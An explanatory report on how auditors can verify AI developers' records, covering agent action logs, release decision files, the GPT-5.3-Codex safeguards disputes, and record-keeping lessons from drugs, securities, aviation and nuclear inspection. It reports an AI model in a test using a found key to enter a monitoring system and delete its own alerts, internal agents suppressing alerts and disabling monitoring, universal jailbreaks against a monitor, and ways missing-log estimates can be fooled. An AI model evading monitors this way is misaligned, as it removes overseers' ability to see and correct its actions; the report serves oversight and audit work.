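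The services an agent deals with can also keep records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services such as banks issue a signed receipt for each action an agent takes with them. The agent's operator can't forge these receipts, but whoever stores them could withhold some, and the rest would still pass every check. Sending copies to several independent stores makes withholding harder, because all of them would have to hide the same receipt.

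Auditors can use ordinary business records in a similar way. If an outside company hosts the model, its bills may show how many requests it handled. If the bill lists 52,000 requests and the log lists 49,000, the missing 3,000 need explaining, although automatic retries might account for some. Network records can reveal website connections missing from the agent's log. Auditors should also check logged actions against these other records, because an action that appears only in the log may never have happened.

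A mismatch between two records can have several causes. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the mail server shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would have the auditor leave the question open until another record shows who sent the email missing from the log.

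This kind of check is weakest at the largest AI developers, many of which run their models on computers they control. They may have no outside bill to compare with the log, so an auditor would have to rely on records kept by a different team, such as the one that manages the computing hardware.

Statistics can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from every record. Suppose a network log contains 900 actions, and a separate record of what had changed by the end of the day contains 800. If 720 actions appear in both, the network log caught 90% of those in the second record. Assuming that it caught 90% of all actions too, the total is:

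900 ÷ 0.90 = 1,000 actions

The two records together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are probably missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting parts of the logging system. In 269 of the 277 usable runs, the true total fell within the estimated range. The study had planned 300 runs, and if the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target. Without the record of what had changed, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

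In simulations, Theodoro compared capture-recapture with numbered entries. When 5% of actions bypassed the numbering system, estimates based on the numbers were almost always wrong, while capture-recapture still covered the true total 93% of the time. But capture-recapture failed when the logs were more likely to lose actions that left no lasting change. Raising the loss of those actions by a fifth cut its success rate to 19%, even though the estimated ranges were almost as narrow as before. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's actions would try to create that pattern, so the method is better suited to measuring accidental losses than to catching deliberate ones.

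## What records would show why a model was released?

Logs can show which version of a model a company released and when, but not why its managers thought the release was safe. Those reasons matter legally under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Many steps in a framework require judgement, such as deciding whether a weakness can wait until after launch or whether a rule applies to the model. If these decisions are made in a meeting and nobody writes down the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether anyone discussed the release at all.

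Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that developers were hiring outsiders to test models for particular dangers, such as hacking ability. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their frameworks.

### What belongs in the file

To reconstruct a release decision, an auditor needs to know what the rules were, what the decision-makers knew, and what they did about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's coding model on 5 February, contains a fair amount of this information, but the full reasons for some decisions it mentions are in internal files.

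The file should start with the framework and the test thresholds in force on the day of release. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a "High" model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). If a later model scores just below a threshold, an auditor will need a dated copy of the thresholds to check that nobody moved the threshold after seeing the score.

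Scores can leave out important behaviour, so the file also needs the raw transcripts of the tests. In one exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex had to get through a simulated network without setting off too many defences. The results table lists the exercise as a fail. But on an early attempt, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts it had caused and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw in the exercise, and the model kept trying similar tricks without success. OpenAI described the episode publicly, but a company that kept only the final scores would have no record of it.

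The auditor also has to know how the company scored refusals. GPT-5.3-Codex declined to answer about 8% of the questions on one biology test, which lowers its published score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. The score used for a decision can therefore differ from the one in the published chart.

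The file should also include known gaps in testing. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking test because of technical problems. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests, but they used earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during the testing. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that worked on every sample request the testers were given.

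OpenAI judged that these jailbreaks were "not blocking", citing their nature and the depth of its other safeguards, and said it would fix them. Those may well have been good reasons, but an auditor would still want to know who made the judgement, what kind of jailbreak would have stopped the launch, and when the fix was due. Records of changes after the release would show whether engineers fixed the jailbreaks.

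Finally, the file needs any objections, the answers to them, and the signature of whoever had authority to approve the release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal Safeguards Report when it found the safeguards sufficient. The public version is a summary that omits details that might help an attacker. An auditor would need the full report, the group's finding, and a record of who accepted the group's advice.

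### A test for each record

Gomez and colleagues pair each kind of record with a test that an auditor could apply to it. They wrote their list for internal auditors and offer it as an illustration. These are some of the pairs:

| Record | What the auditor would test |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Did it ever stop or substantially change a development or release decision? |
| Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Did any release go ahead despite recorded dissent or unresolved safety concerns? |
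| Statement of how much risk the company accepts | Did actual releases breach its numerical limits, or rely on exceptions? |
| Saved model weights | Do the safety-tested version and the released version match? |
| Change logs for training code and settings | Did anyone make unauthorised or undocumented changes? |
| Unredacted red-team reports | How serious were the successful attacks, and did the fixes address causes or only the prompts that testers used? |
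| Incident reports | Did the company change the model, its controls or its policies in response? |

If the weights don't match, the company has something specific to explain. A framework that has never stopped a release is harder to interpret, because the company may have ignored it or built only models that met it. Minutes that show no dissent are also ambiguous, because someone may have objected without it being written down.

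### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

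OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI published this reading in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

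The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards. The system card treats the disputed wording as a rule about internal deployment. It also concedes that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on those risks, because it wasn't done in real time and so couldn't prevent harm. If the rule applied to every "high" model, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it complied.

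If the narrower reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the public evidence is mixed. OpenAI said it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But in one test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular, it solved none of the challenges. Without a threshold, an auditor would have no clear criterion to apply.

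The most useful record would be the Safety Advisory Group's pre-release decision, with its reasons. If the group considered autonomy and concluded that the safeguards weren't required, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. If it thought they were required and let the launch go ahead anyway, the Midas Project would be right. If it never discussed the question, OpenAI may have arrived at the narrower reading later. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, so an auditor should also ask for the message in which someone first pointed this out and any records of how staff had read the rule until then. Past practice wouldn't help much, because this was the first model OpenAI had treated as "high" for cybersecurity.

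Those records would show what OpenAI decided and when. A court might still have to rule on whether SB 53 holds a company to the words of its framework or to what the company meant by them. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

A second dispute, in September, concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. Under this framework, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. It instead published assessments under its older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. The group alleged at least three violations,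 each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that the newer document explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements.

An internal record could resolve more of this dispute than of the first one. If staff assigned the tiers before each release, the remaining question is whether OpenAI also had to publish them. If nobody assigned them, OpenAI skipped a step in its own framework.

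### Models that nobody releases

Unlike a public release, which has a date and usually a system card, internal use of a model may have neither, even when a framework restricts it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development continues on models with "critical" hacking ability, as Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July. He thought that a model involved in the attack on Hugging Face appeared to meet that description. The decision to keep working on such a model needs a record, and a company can make that decision simply by carrying on.

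The attack also shows how little a company may know about its own unreleased models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during experiments, broke its internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

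These allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The gap between the counts of 80 and 27 could mean that OpenAI withheld incidents or that the counts used different definitions. A register of every incident, with the reason it was or wasn't disclosed, would let an auditor determine which explanation is correct.

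For internal models, companies could record the decision whenever staff give a model internet access, switch off a safeguard for a test, or let people outside the development team use it. Each record would need to include an approver and an end date. Illinois's law partly covers this. According to the law firm Cooley, it requires a developer's framework to provide for reviewing risk assessments and safeguards before "significant internal use" as well as before deployment. An auditor would need usage records to tell when internal use became significant.

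In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring would record what the models did, but staff would still have to write down why they let a test continue. The records would also need protection from the models. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone.

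Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the Hugging Face attack, Park reported for the news site Forkast. Such a demand protects only the evidence the company still has. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted key incident data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated.

### Would people still write candidly?

People choose their words carefully when they expect a regulator to read them. An engineer who would have written "this test is worthless" might write "further validation may be beneficial", or make a phone call instead. Staff may switch to private messaging apps, as some in finance have done, and managers may copy a lawyer into every discussion in the hope of keeping it confidential. The file would look complete but omit the real argument. The company might also make worse decisions, because managers can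 more easily ignore an objection that nobody wrote down.

Companies have reason to worry about what an audit could expose. Cooley warns that reports under the Illinois law could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits.

Attorney-client privilege is the US rule that protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't cover an ordinary business discussion just because a lawyer was copied in, and it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a manager asks the company's lawyer whether the framework requires a certain safeguard, the question and answer are probably privileged, but the test results and the decision to launch are not. A law can therefore require a record of the decision without requiring the company to reveal its legal advice.

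The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a harder case because OpenAI's reason for not applying the safeguards was an interpretation of its own rule. If a company's lawyers supplied such an interpretation, the best evidence of its reasons might be privileged. Showing that advice to an outside auditor could waive the privilege and let opponents in a later lawsuit demand it, so the company would have a good reason to withhold it. Legislators could specify that showing privileged documents to a required auditor doesn't waive the privilege. US banking law already has a similar rule for documents that banks give their regulators.

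Regulators could also limit what staff have to write down. A decision record could contain the decision, the evidence, the reasons and any unresolved objections, without a transcript of the debate. It could identify objectors by role instead of name, to protect engineers who criticise a product the chief executive favours. Staff would then be free to argue loosely beforehand, though in a small team everyone might still know who "a member of the security team" was.

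The person who signs the record would have to state whether any objections remained unresolved, and colleagues could contradict a false statement. The California and Illinois laws both include whistleblower protections and internal reporting channels, according to Cooley. An engineer whose objection was left out of the minutes could report it through one of these channels, which would give an auditor a second record, by a different author, to compare with the first. This depends on the engineer finding out about the omission and being willing to risk reporting it.

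## How do other regulated industries keep records that inspectors can rely on?

Drug makers, stockbrokers, airlines and nuclear plants all keep records for government inspectors, and each industry has had false or missing records. Drug and securities rules try to make every change to a record visible. Aviation rules specify what flight recorders must capture, and nuclear inspectors compare records with the nuclear material itself. Lawmakers writing AI rules could borrow from all four, though there is no agreement on what to measure in a model's behaviour, and software has no physical stock to check records against.

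### Medicines and the audit trail

Since 1997, the US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set conditions for the electronic records that drug makers keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide the earlier information. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA copy it. By contrast, Illinois's AI law lets a developer forbid its auditor from copying anything.

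Regulators want data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate, which they shorten to ALCOA. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance on good manufacturing practice, explains how this works in a laboratory. Suppose a chemist measures the active ingredient in a batch of tablets and gets 93% of the labelled dose, when the minimum is 95%. The measuring software lets the chemist redraw the graph's baseline, which might change the result to 95.2%. Even if the chemist has a good reason to do this, the company must keep both results, and the audit trail should show who reprocessed the data, when and why.

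The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired result. Some laboratories disguised this by testing real samples in what they called trial runs of the equipment. A company can set aside a failed result if it has a documented scientific reason, but the result stays in the batch's file. AI developers could test into compliance in a similar way by running a safety test informally, adjusting the model or the test, and recording only the final attempt.

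An audit trail is useful only if other controls support it. If several chemists share a login, the trail can't show which of them changed a result, so the FDA doesn't allow shared accounts for anyone who can alter data. It also wants system administrators to be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. Laboratory software should save each step as it happens, including aborted runs. Before a company releases a batch, its quality unit must review the audit trail along with the rest of the batch's file.

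Drug makers complained that Part 11 was expensive and could discourage new technology, according to FDA guidance on the rule's scope. In 2003 the agency narrowed its interpretation of the rule and said it would use discretion in enforcing some requirements, including those for audit trails. Other manufacturing rules still required companies to keep complete test data.

In May 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its strength over time. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates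 it reported. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart.

Reliable timestamps from the laboratory equipment would have contradicted those dates, but someone had to know to check the timestamps. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, had taken his concerns to the FDA in 2005. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that a court unsealed a whistleblower lawsuit on the day of the plea.

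Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The FDA had already blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs. Under a 2011 deal described in the Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013), the company had to ensure that its data were accurate and accept extra third-party oversight. The FDA's 2018 guidance likewise suggests that companies with data problems might hire an outside auditor and move the people responsible for the problems away from the data.

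### Stockbrokers and unrecorded messages

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep records of their trades, accounts and business messages. Its Rule 17a-4 used to require brokers who kept these records electronically to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The SEC changed the rule in October 2022, and brokers can now use either this kind of storage or a system that allows changes but keeps a full audit trail.

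According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a broker-dealer's audit trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original record. If a broker changes the price on a stored trade record from $50.10 to $50.01, an examiner must be able to recover the $50.10.

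Unalterable storage is simpler to check, but it suits a finished document better than a working database. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), the SEC had found that many brokers did business on systems they constantly updated, so they needed a separate archive to comply. The audit-trail option lets them keep official records in the systems they use every day.

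The audit trail covers only final versions of required records. For example, WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that a broker must track changes to the finished daily list of purchases and sales, but not each update during the day. A similar rule for AI would need to define when a document becomes final, since an early draft of a risk assessment may contain a warning that the final version omits.

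The rule also requires a senior executive or an outside company to promise to provide the records to regulators. If a cloud company stores the records, it can instead promise not to obstruct regulators' access, provided that the broker can reach them without the cloud company's help. Examiners can ask for a record and its audit trail in a reasonably usable electronic format. For trades, regulators also have a market-wide database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, whose cost has been controversial.

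None of this helps if a message never enters the system. From 2021, the SEC found that bankers and brokers were discussing business on WhatsApp and in personal texts. In one group of 26 cases in August 2024, the firms admitted that staff at several levels, including supervisors and senior managers, had sent messages the firms should have kept, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M*.

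The firms paid more than $390 million between them. They also had to hire independent compliance consultants, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Nets 26 More Settlements* (2024). The SEC has brought 95 such cases since its 2022 financial year, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, an average of about $24 million per case.

Under new leadership, the SEC has since disowned these cases. Its statement on enforcement results called them a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors (SEC, 2026). That is a reasonable point about priorities, but direct harm is a difficult test for a record-keeping rule, because the missing messages may be the evidence that would have shown it.

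The rule hasn't changed. Choe and Patrone (2026) report in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that a federal judge recently refused to dismiss similar claims, writing that "as of now, the rules say what they say". FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, is still penalising firms, according to Hoyle (2026) in *FINRA Is Still Following Off-Channel Enforcement Even If the SEC Isn’t Leading*. Hoyle works for MirrorWeb, which sells archiving services and so benefits if firms remain worried.

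The SEC also lost some of its own records. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) describes how the agency deleted nearly a year of texts from the phone of Gary Gensler, its chair during most of the messaging cases. In July 2023, while Gensler was still using the phone, it stopped connecting to the system that managed the agency's devices. The following month, the IT department set the system to wipe any device that had not connected for 45 days, because it assumed nobody was using such devices.

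The wipe removed the agency's apps from Gensler's phone on 6 September but left the texts intact. Staff trying to fix the phone then reset it completely, which deleted the texts and the phone's own logs. Four inventory reports and an automated email had flagged the phone as inactive, but nobody had followed up. The SEC Office of Inspector General couldn't determine why the phone had lost contact, because the IT department hadn't kept the necessary logs. The SEC has since disabled texting for most of its staff and made additional backups of senior officials' data.

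### Flight recorders

A large airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from its instruments and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. For airliners built since August 2002, US rules list 88 parameters that the data recorder must capture, including time, altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. The rules set each parameter's range, accuracy and sampling rate. For example, the recorder must sample altitude once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second. An investigator therefore knows which measurements the recorder should contain before opening it.

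The recorder's memory also has to survive the crash. Under current standards, manufacturers test it against an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and a month at the pressure found 6,000 metres under the sea. An underwater beacon helps searchers find the recorder.

FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, notes that voice recorders pick up engine noise, warnings and clicks as well as conversation, and that investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events. But the recorders run in a loop that overwrites the oldest audio. The first models, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and later rules required two hours.

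Two hours of cockpit audio is usually enough after a crash, because the recorder stops when the aircraft loses power, but it is often too little after a near miss. In July 2017, an Air Canada flight approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of what the pilots had noticed or discussed.

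The NTSB listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 in which cockpit voice recorders had overwritten their audio. In 2018 it asked the FAA to require recorders on new aircraft to keep 25 hours of audio. In January 2024 it said that overwritten recordings had hampered at least 14 more investigations since 2018.

One of these events had happened earlier that month, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that nobody pulled the circuit breaker to stop the recorder after the plane landed, so it overwrote all the audio. Either a longer loop or a reliable procedure for switching the recorder off would have saved the audio, and the NTSB (2025) called for both in its final report.

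A missing paper record was more closely connected to the cause. Boeing's staff had not documented removing the panel at the factory and had not put back four critical bolts, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The NTSB also criticised the FAA, whose surveillance and audit planning had failed to identify and resolve Boeing's recurring record-keeping problems. Inspectors can miss a pattern of poor records even in an industry they have supervised for decades.

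In May 2024, Congress required airliners to carry cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. The requirement applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025 and will apply to existing ones from 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Europe had already required 25 hours on large aircraft built since January 2021. The extra recording time is cheap to add to a new aircraft, at no more than about $5,200 per recorder by the FAA's estimate.

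Pilots' unions objected that longer recordings would expose crews to discipline, lawsuits and prosecution, including for things they said on earlier, unrelated flights. Some also feared that pilots would censor themselves and so communicate less well in an emergency. The FAA replied that its rules already forbid it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or take action against a pilot's licence. Federal law also bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, although the agency releases relevant parts of the transcript.

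These protections have a large gap because the FAA doesn't control what an airline does with a recording once the airline has the recorder back. The FAA told pilots to raise that concern with their employers.

### Weighing nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their accounts. Plant operators measure the material they receive, ship and hold, and national authorities report the figures to the agency. The IAEA looks for losses of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb.

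An operator closes its books at regular intervals and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 125.0 kilograms of plutonium, receives 80.0, ships 72.6 and finds 130.0 at the next stocktake:

125.0 + 80.0 − 72.6 − 130.0 = 2.4 kg

Someone may have stolen 2.4 kilograms, but the material could also be stuck inside the equipment, or the measurements could be slightly wrong. Suppose each stocktake has a typical error of 0.6 kilograms, and the totals for receipts and shipments have errors of 0.4 each. If the errors are independent, they combine as squares:

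√(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.0 kg

The shortfall is more than twice the typical error. Measurement error alone would produce one this large only about once in a hundred stocktakes, so inspectors would want an explanation, but they couldn't conclude it was theft.

This calculation uses the operator's own figures, so a thief who had taken 8 kilograms could hide the loss by leaving the empty cans on the shelf and listing them as full. Inspectors therefore pick items at random from the stock list, weigh them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. If the closing stock is in 130 cans of 1 kilogram each and eight are empty, an inspector who measures 32 cans has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. A thief could also take 100 grams from each of 80 cans and leave none empty, so inspectors measure some items more precisely to detect small losses.

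Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. The IAEA can also compare the sender's record of a shipment with the recipient's.

Measurement can't always account for all the material in a plant. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of the plutonium on the books of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had become stuck in the equipment, mostly as dust, where neither the operator nor the inspectors could measure it precisely. That was almost nine times the amount whose loss the IAEA aims to detect. The operator shut the plant, took equipment apart to recover the plutonium and installed new equipment that trapped less of it. In 1996 it reported that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.

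The problem gets worse as plants get bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. Inspectors at such plants draw up balances more often and rely more on cameras and monitoring equipment.

In the 1980s the IAEA inspected the material Iraq had declared, but the country was also running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol provide more information and let inspectors visit more places, including some with no declared material. Inspectors can also take swabs and test the dust for traces of undeclared work.

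### Fixing the contents in advance

AI laws could list the fields that every system must log, as aviation rules do for flight recorders, for the parts of a system that have clear definitions. These fields could include the model version and any human approval. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification.

The list can't yet cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour, because nobody has an agreed way to measure deception or a model's willingness to sabotage a test, as engineers do for altitude. A developer could store billions of numbers from inside the network without knowing which of them an investigator would need.

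Early flight data recorders captured about five measurements, and regulators required more as technology improved and accidents showed what was missing. The list of required AI records could also start short, with inputs, outputs and actions, and add measurements of behaviour when researchers agree on how to make them.

### Finding something outside the records to check

Nuclear inspectors can check a facility's records against its stock because any plutonium removed will be missing from the store. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. An auditor also can't weigh training data to find out whether a developer used more than it declared.

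Computing hardware is the closest equivalent, because chips are physical objects that can do only so much work in a month. An auditor could apply the nuclear formula to chip-hours. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 13.7 million, including idle time:

14.4 million − 13.7 million = 0.7 million unaccounted for

If those chips work at the rate assumed in the earlier training example, the missing hours could supply about 10²⁴ operations. That is 1% of the threshold in the California and Illinois laws, so one month's gap couldn't hide the training of a frontier model from scratch, but it could hide a lot of fine-tuning. Five months of similar gaps would cover the whole reinforcement-learning run that pushed the example model over the threshold. An auditor might not notice the gap, because it is smaller than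 the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve for computing logs.

The balance would also cover only the chips the auditor knew about. A developer that rented computing abroad under another name would pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared sites. Even a perfect balance would not show whether the company had removed dangerous material from the training data, because it would measure only how much computing a job used.

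### Keeping records until the harm shows

Drug makers must generally keep a batch's production records until at least a year after its expiry date, so the records outlast the period when patients should be taking the drug. The voice recorder's two-hour limit was not tied to how long people might take to notice a problem. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of the rejected job applicant.

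Legislators could tie an AI log's retention period to the deadline for bringing a complaint. Setting a period for the model itself is harder because it has no expiry date. If a developer publishes the weights, people can keep using them long after the developer stops supporting the model.

A longer retention period won't save records if nobody stops the automatic process that deletes them. Alaska Airlines lost its audio and the SEC lost its chair's texts when equipment erased them as it had been set to do. After an AI incident, someone needs the duty and the technical ability to suspend deletion immediately, including by cloud companies that store some of the logs.

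### Penalties for what is missing

US drug law is unusually strict about poor records. It treats a drug as adulterated if the factory failed to follow good manufacturing practice, which includes record-keeping, even if the drug is fine. A company with an incomplete batch file may therefore be unable to sell that batch legally. Legislators could apply the same principle to AI by barring a developer from releasing a model without a record linking it to its safety tests.

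This is technically possible, but it could be harsh on a small company that made a clerical mistake. Securities law allows a milder penalty. The SEC can fine a firm for missing messages without proving that they concealed anything. But the SEC's change of direction shows that a penalty depends on officials being willing to use it.

### Protecting people who speak freely

Aviation's protection for voice recordings would be a poor fit for most AI compliance records. Auditors check test logs and release approvals to find out whether a company broke a rule, and the audit would be of little use to a regulator that couldn't act on those records. The FDA and SEC use records to punish violations, and aviation regulators can punish the falsification of maintenance records.

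The protection might work for accounts that people give after an accident. An engineer would probably explain more openly why a monitoring system failed if the regulator couldn't use that explanation to fine the company or the engineer. The regulator could still use logs and approvals for enforcement, even if a company attached them to an interview. But as with pilots, an AI engineer's employer could still read what the engineer said and dismiss them for it.

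## How does an auditor get from records to a finding?

An auditor first decides what the audit covers, turns each rule into something testable, and works out where a breach is most likely. The auditor then tests the company's controls and perhaps its model, investigates anything that went wrong, and signs a conclusion.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a member of the safety team to approve every model release and every change to a safety filter before it takes effect. During the year the audit covers, the developer released six models and changed its filters 1,200 times. It claims it followed the rule every time.

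### Scope and risk

The scope lists the rules, systems and months the audit covers. Here, the auditor would have to decide whether "every model release" includes models that only staff can use. The auditor also needs to be able to widen the scope, because some problems emerge only during the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined.

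In the risk assessment, the auditor looks for places where a breach would be most likely or do the most harm. An engineer who can both write and approve a filter change is an obvious risk, and so is a release that managers rushed to beat a competitor. The auditor spends more time on these than on routine changes.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the possible evidence into four tiers:

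- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which show how a company intends to govern itself
- procedural, such as approval emails, which show how it puts those intentions into practice
- operational, such as staff interviews, which show how people do the work from day to day
- technical, such as system logs and tests of the model

The "minimalist" review they describe uses only structural evidence, so a reviewer could confirm that the developer has a safety team with the power to approve filter changes without seeing any approvals. Their "comprehensive" version uses all four tiers and pairs a large accounting firm with specialists in testing AI models, because accountants usually know little about frontier AI and the specialists usually know little about running compliance reviews.

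### Criteria too vague to test

The approval rule is fairly easy to test, but many commitments aren't. If the framework instead required "appropriate" mitigations, it would be unclear whether a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests was good enough. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company can't violate this policy by consulting no one, because "may" doesn't require it to consult anyone. They suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation, so that an auditor could check whether those conditions arose and whether the company then sought outside input.

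An auditor can grade a vague commitment as it stands, which takes little work but leaves most of the judgement to the auditor. Alternatively, the company can break the commitment into controls. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after deployment. The five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether the company has implemented each one. A company could also have its processes scored on a five-level maturity scale, where the target is often level three.

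Controls make a vague promise testable, but whoever writes them decides how demanding the promise is. A company could hold every meeting the controls require and still have an inaccurate safety case. An auditor should therefore define words like "appropriate" before seeing the evidence, and explain the definitions in the report. If no definition is reasonable, the auditor can report that the commitment is untestable. Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers list every commitment that needs clearer wording, which would at least help the next audit.

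### Testing the controls

An auditor first asks whether a control would prevent a breach if everyone followed it. The auditor might trace one filter change from the engineer's request to its launch. Suppose the developer's software blocks each change until someone on the safety team approves it, but engineers can bypass the block in an emergency and nobody reviews the bypasses afterwards. The auditor can report this as a weakness in the control's design even if nobody has misused the bypass.

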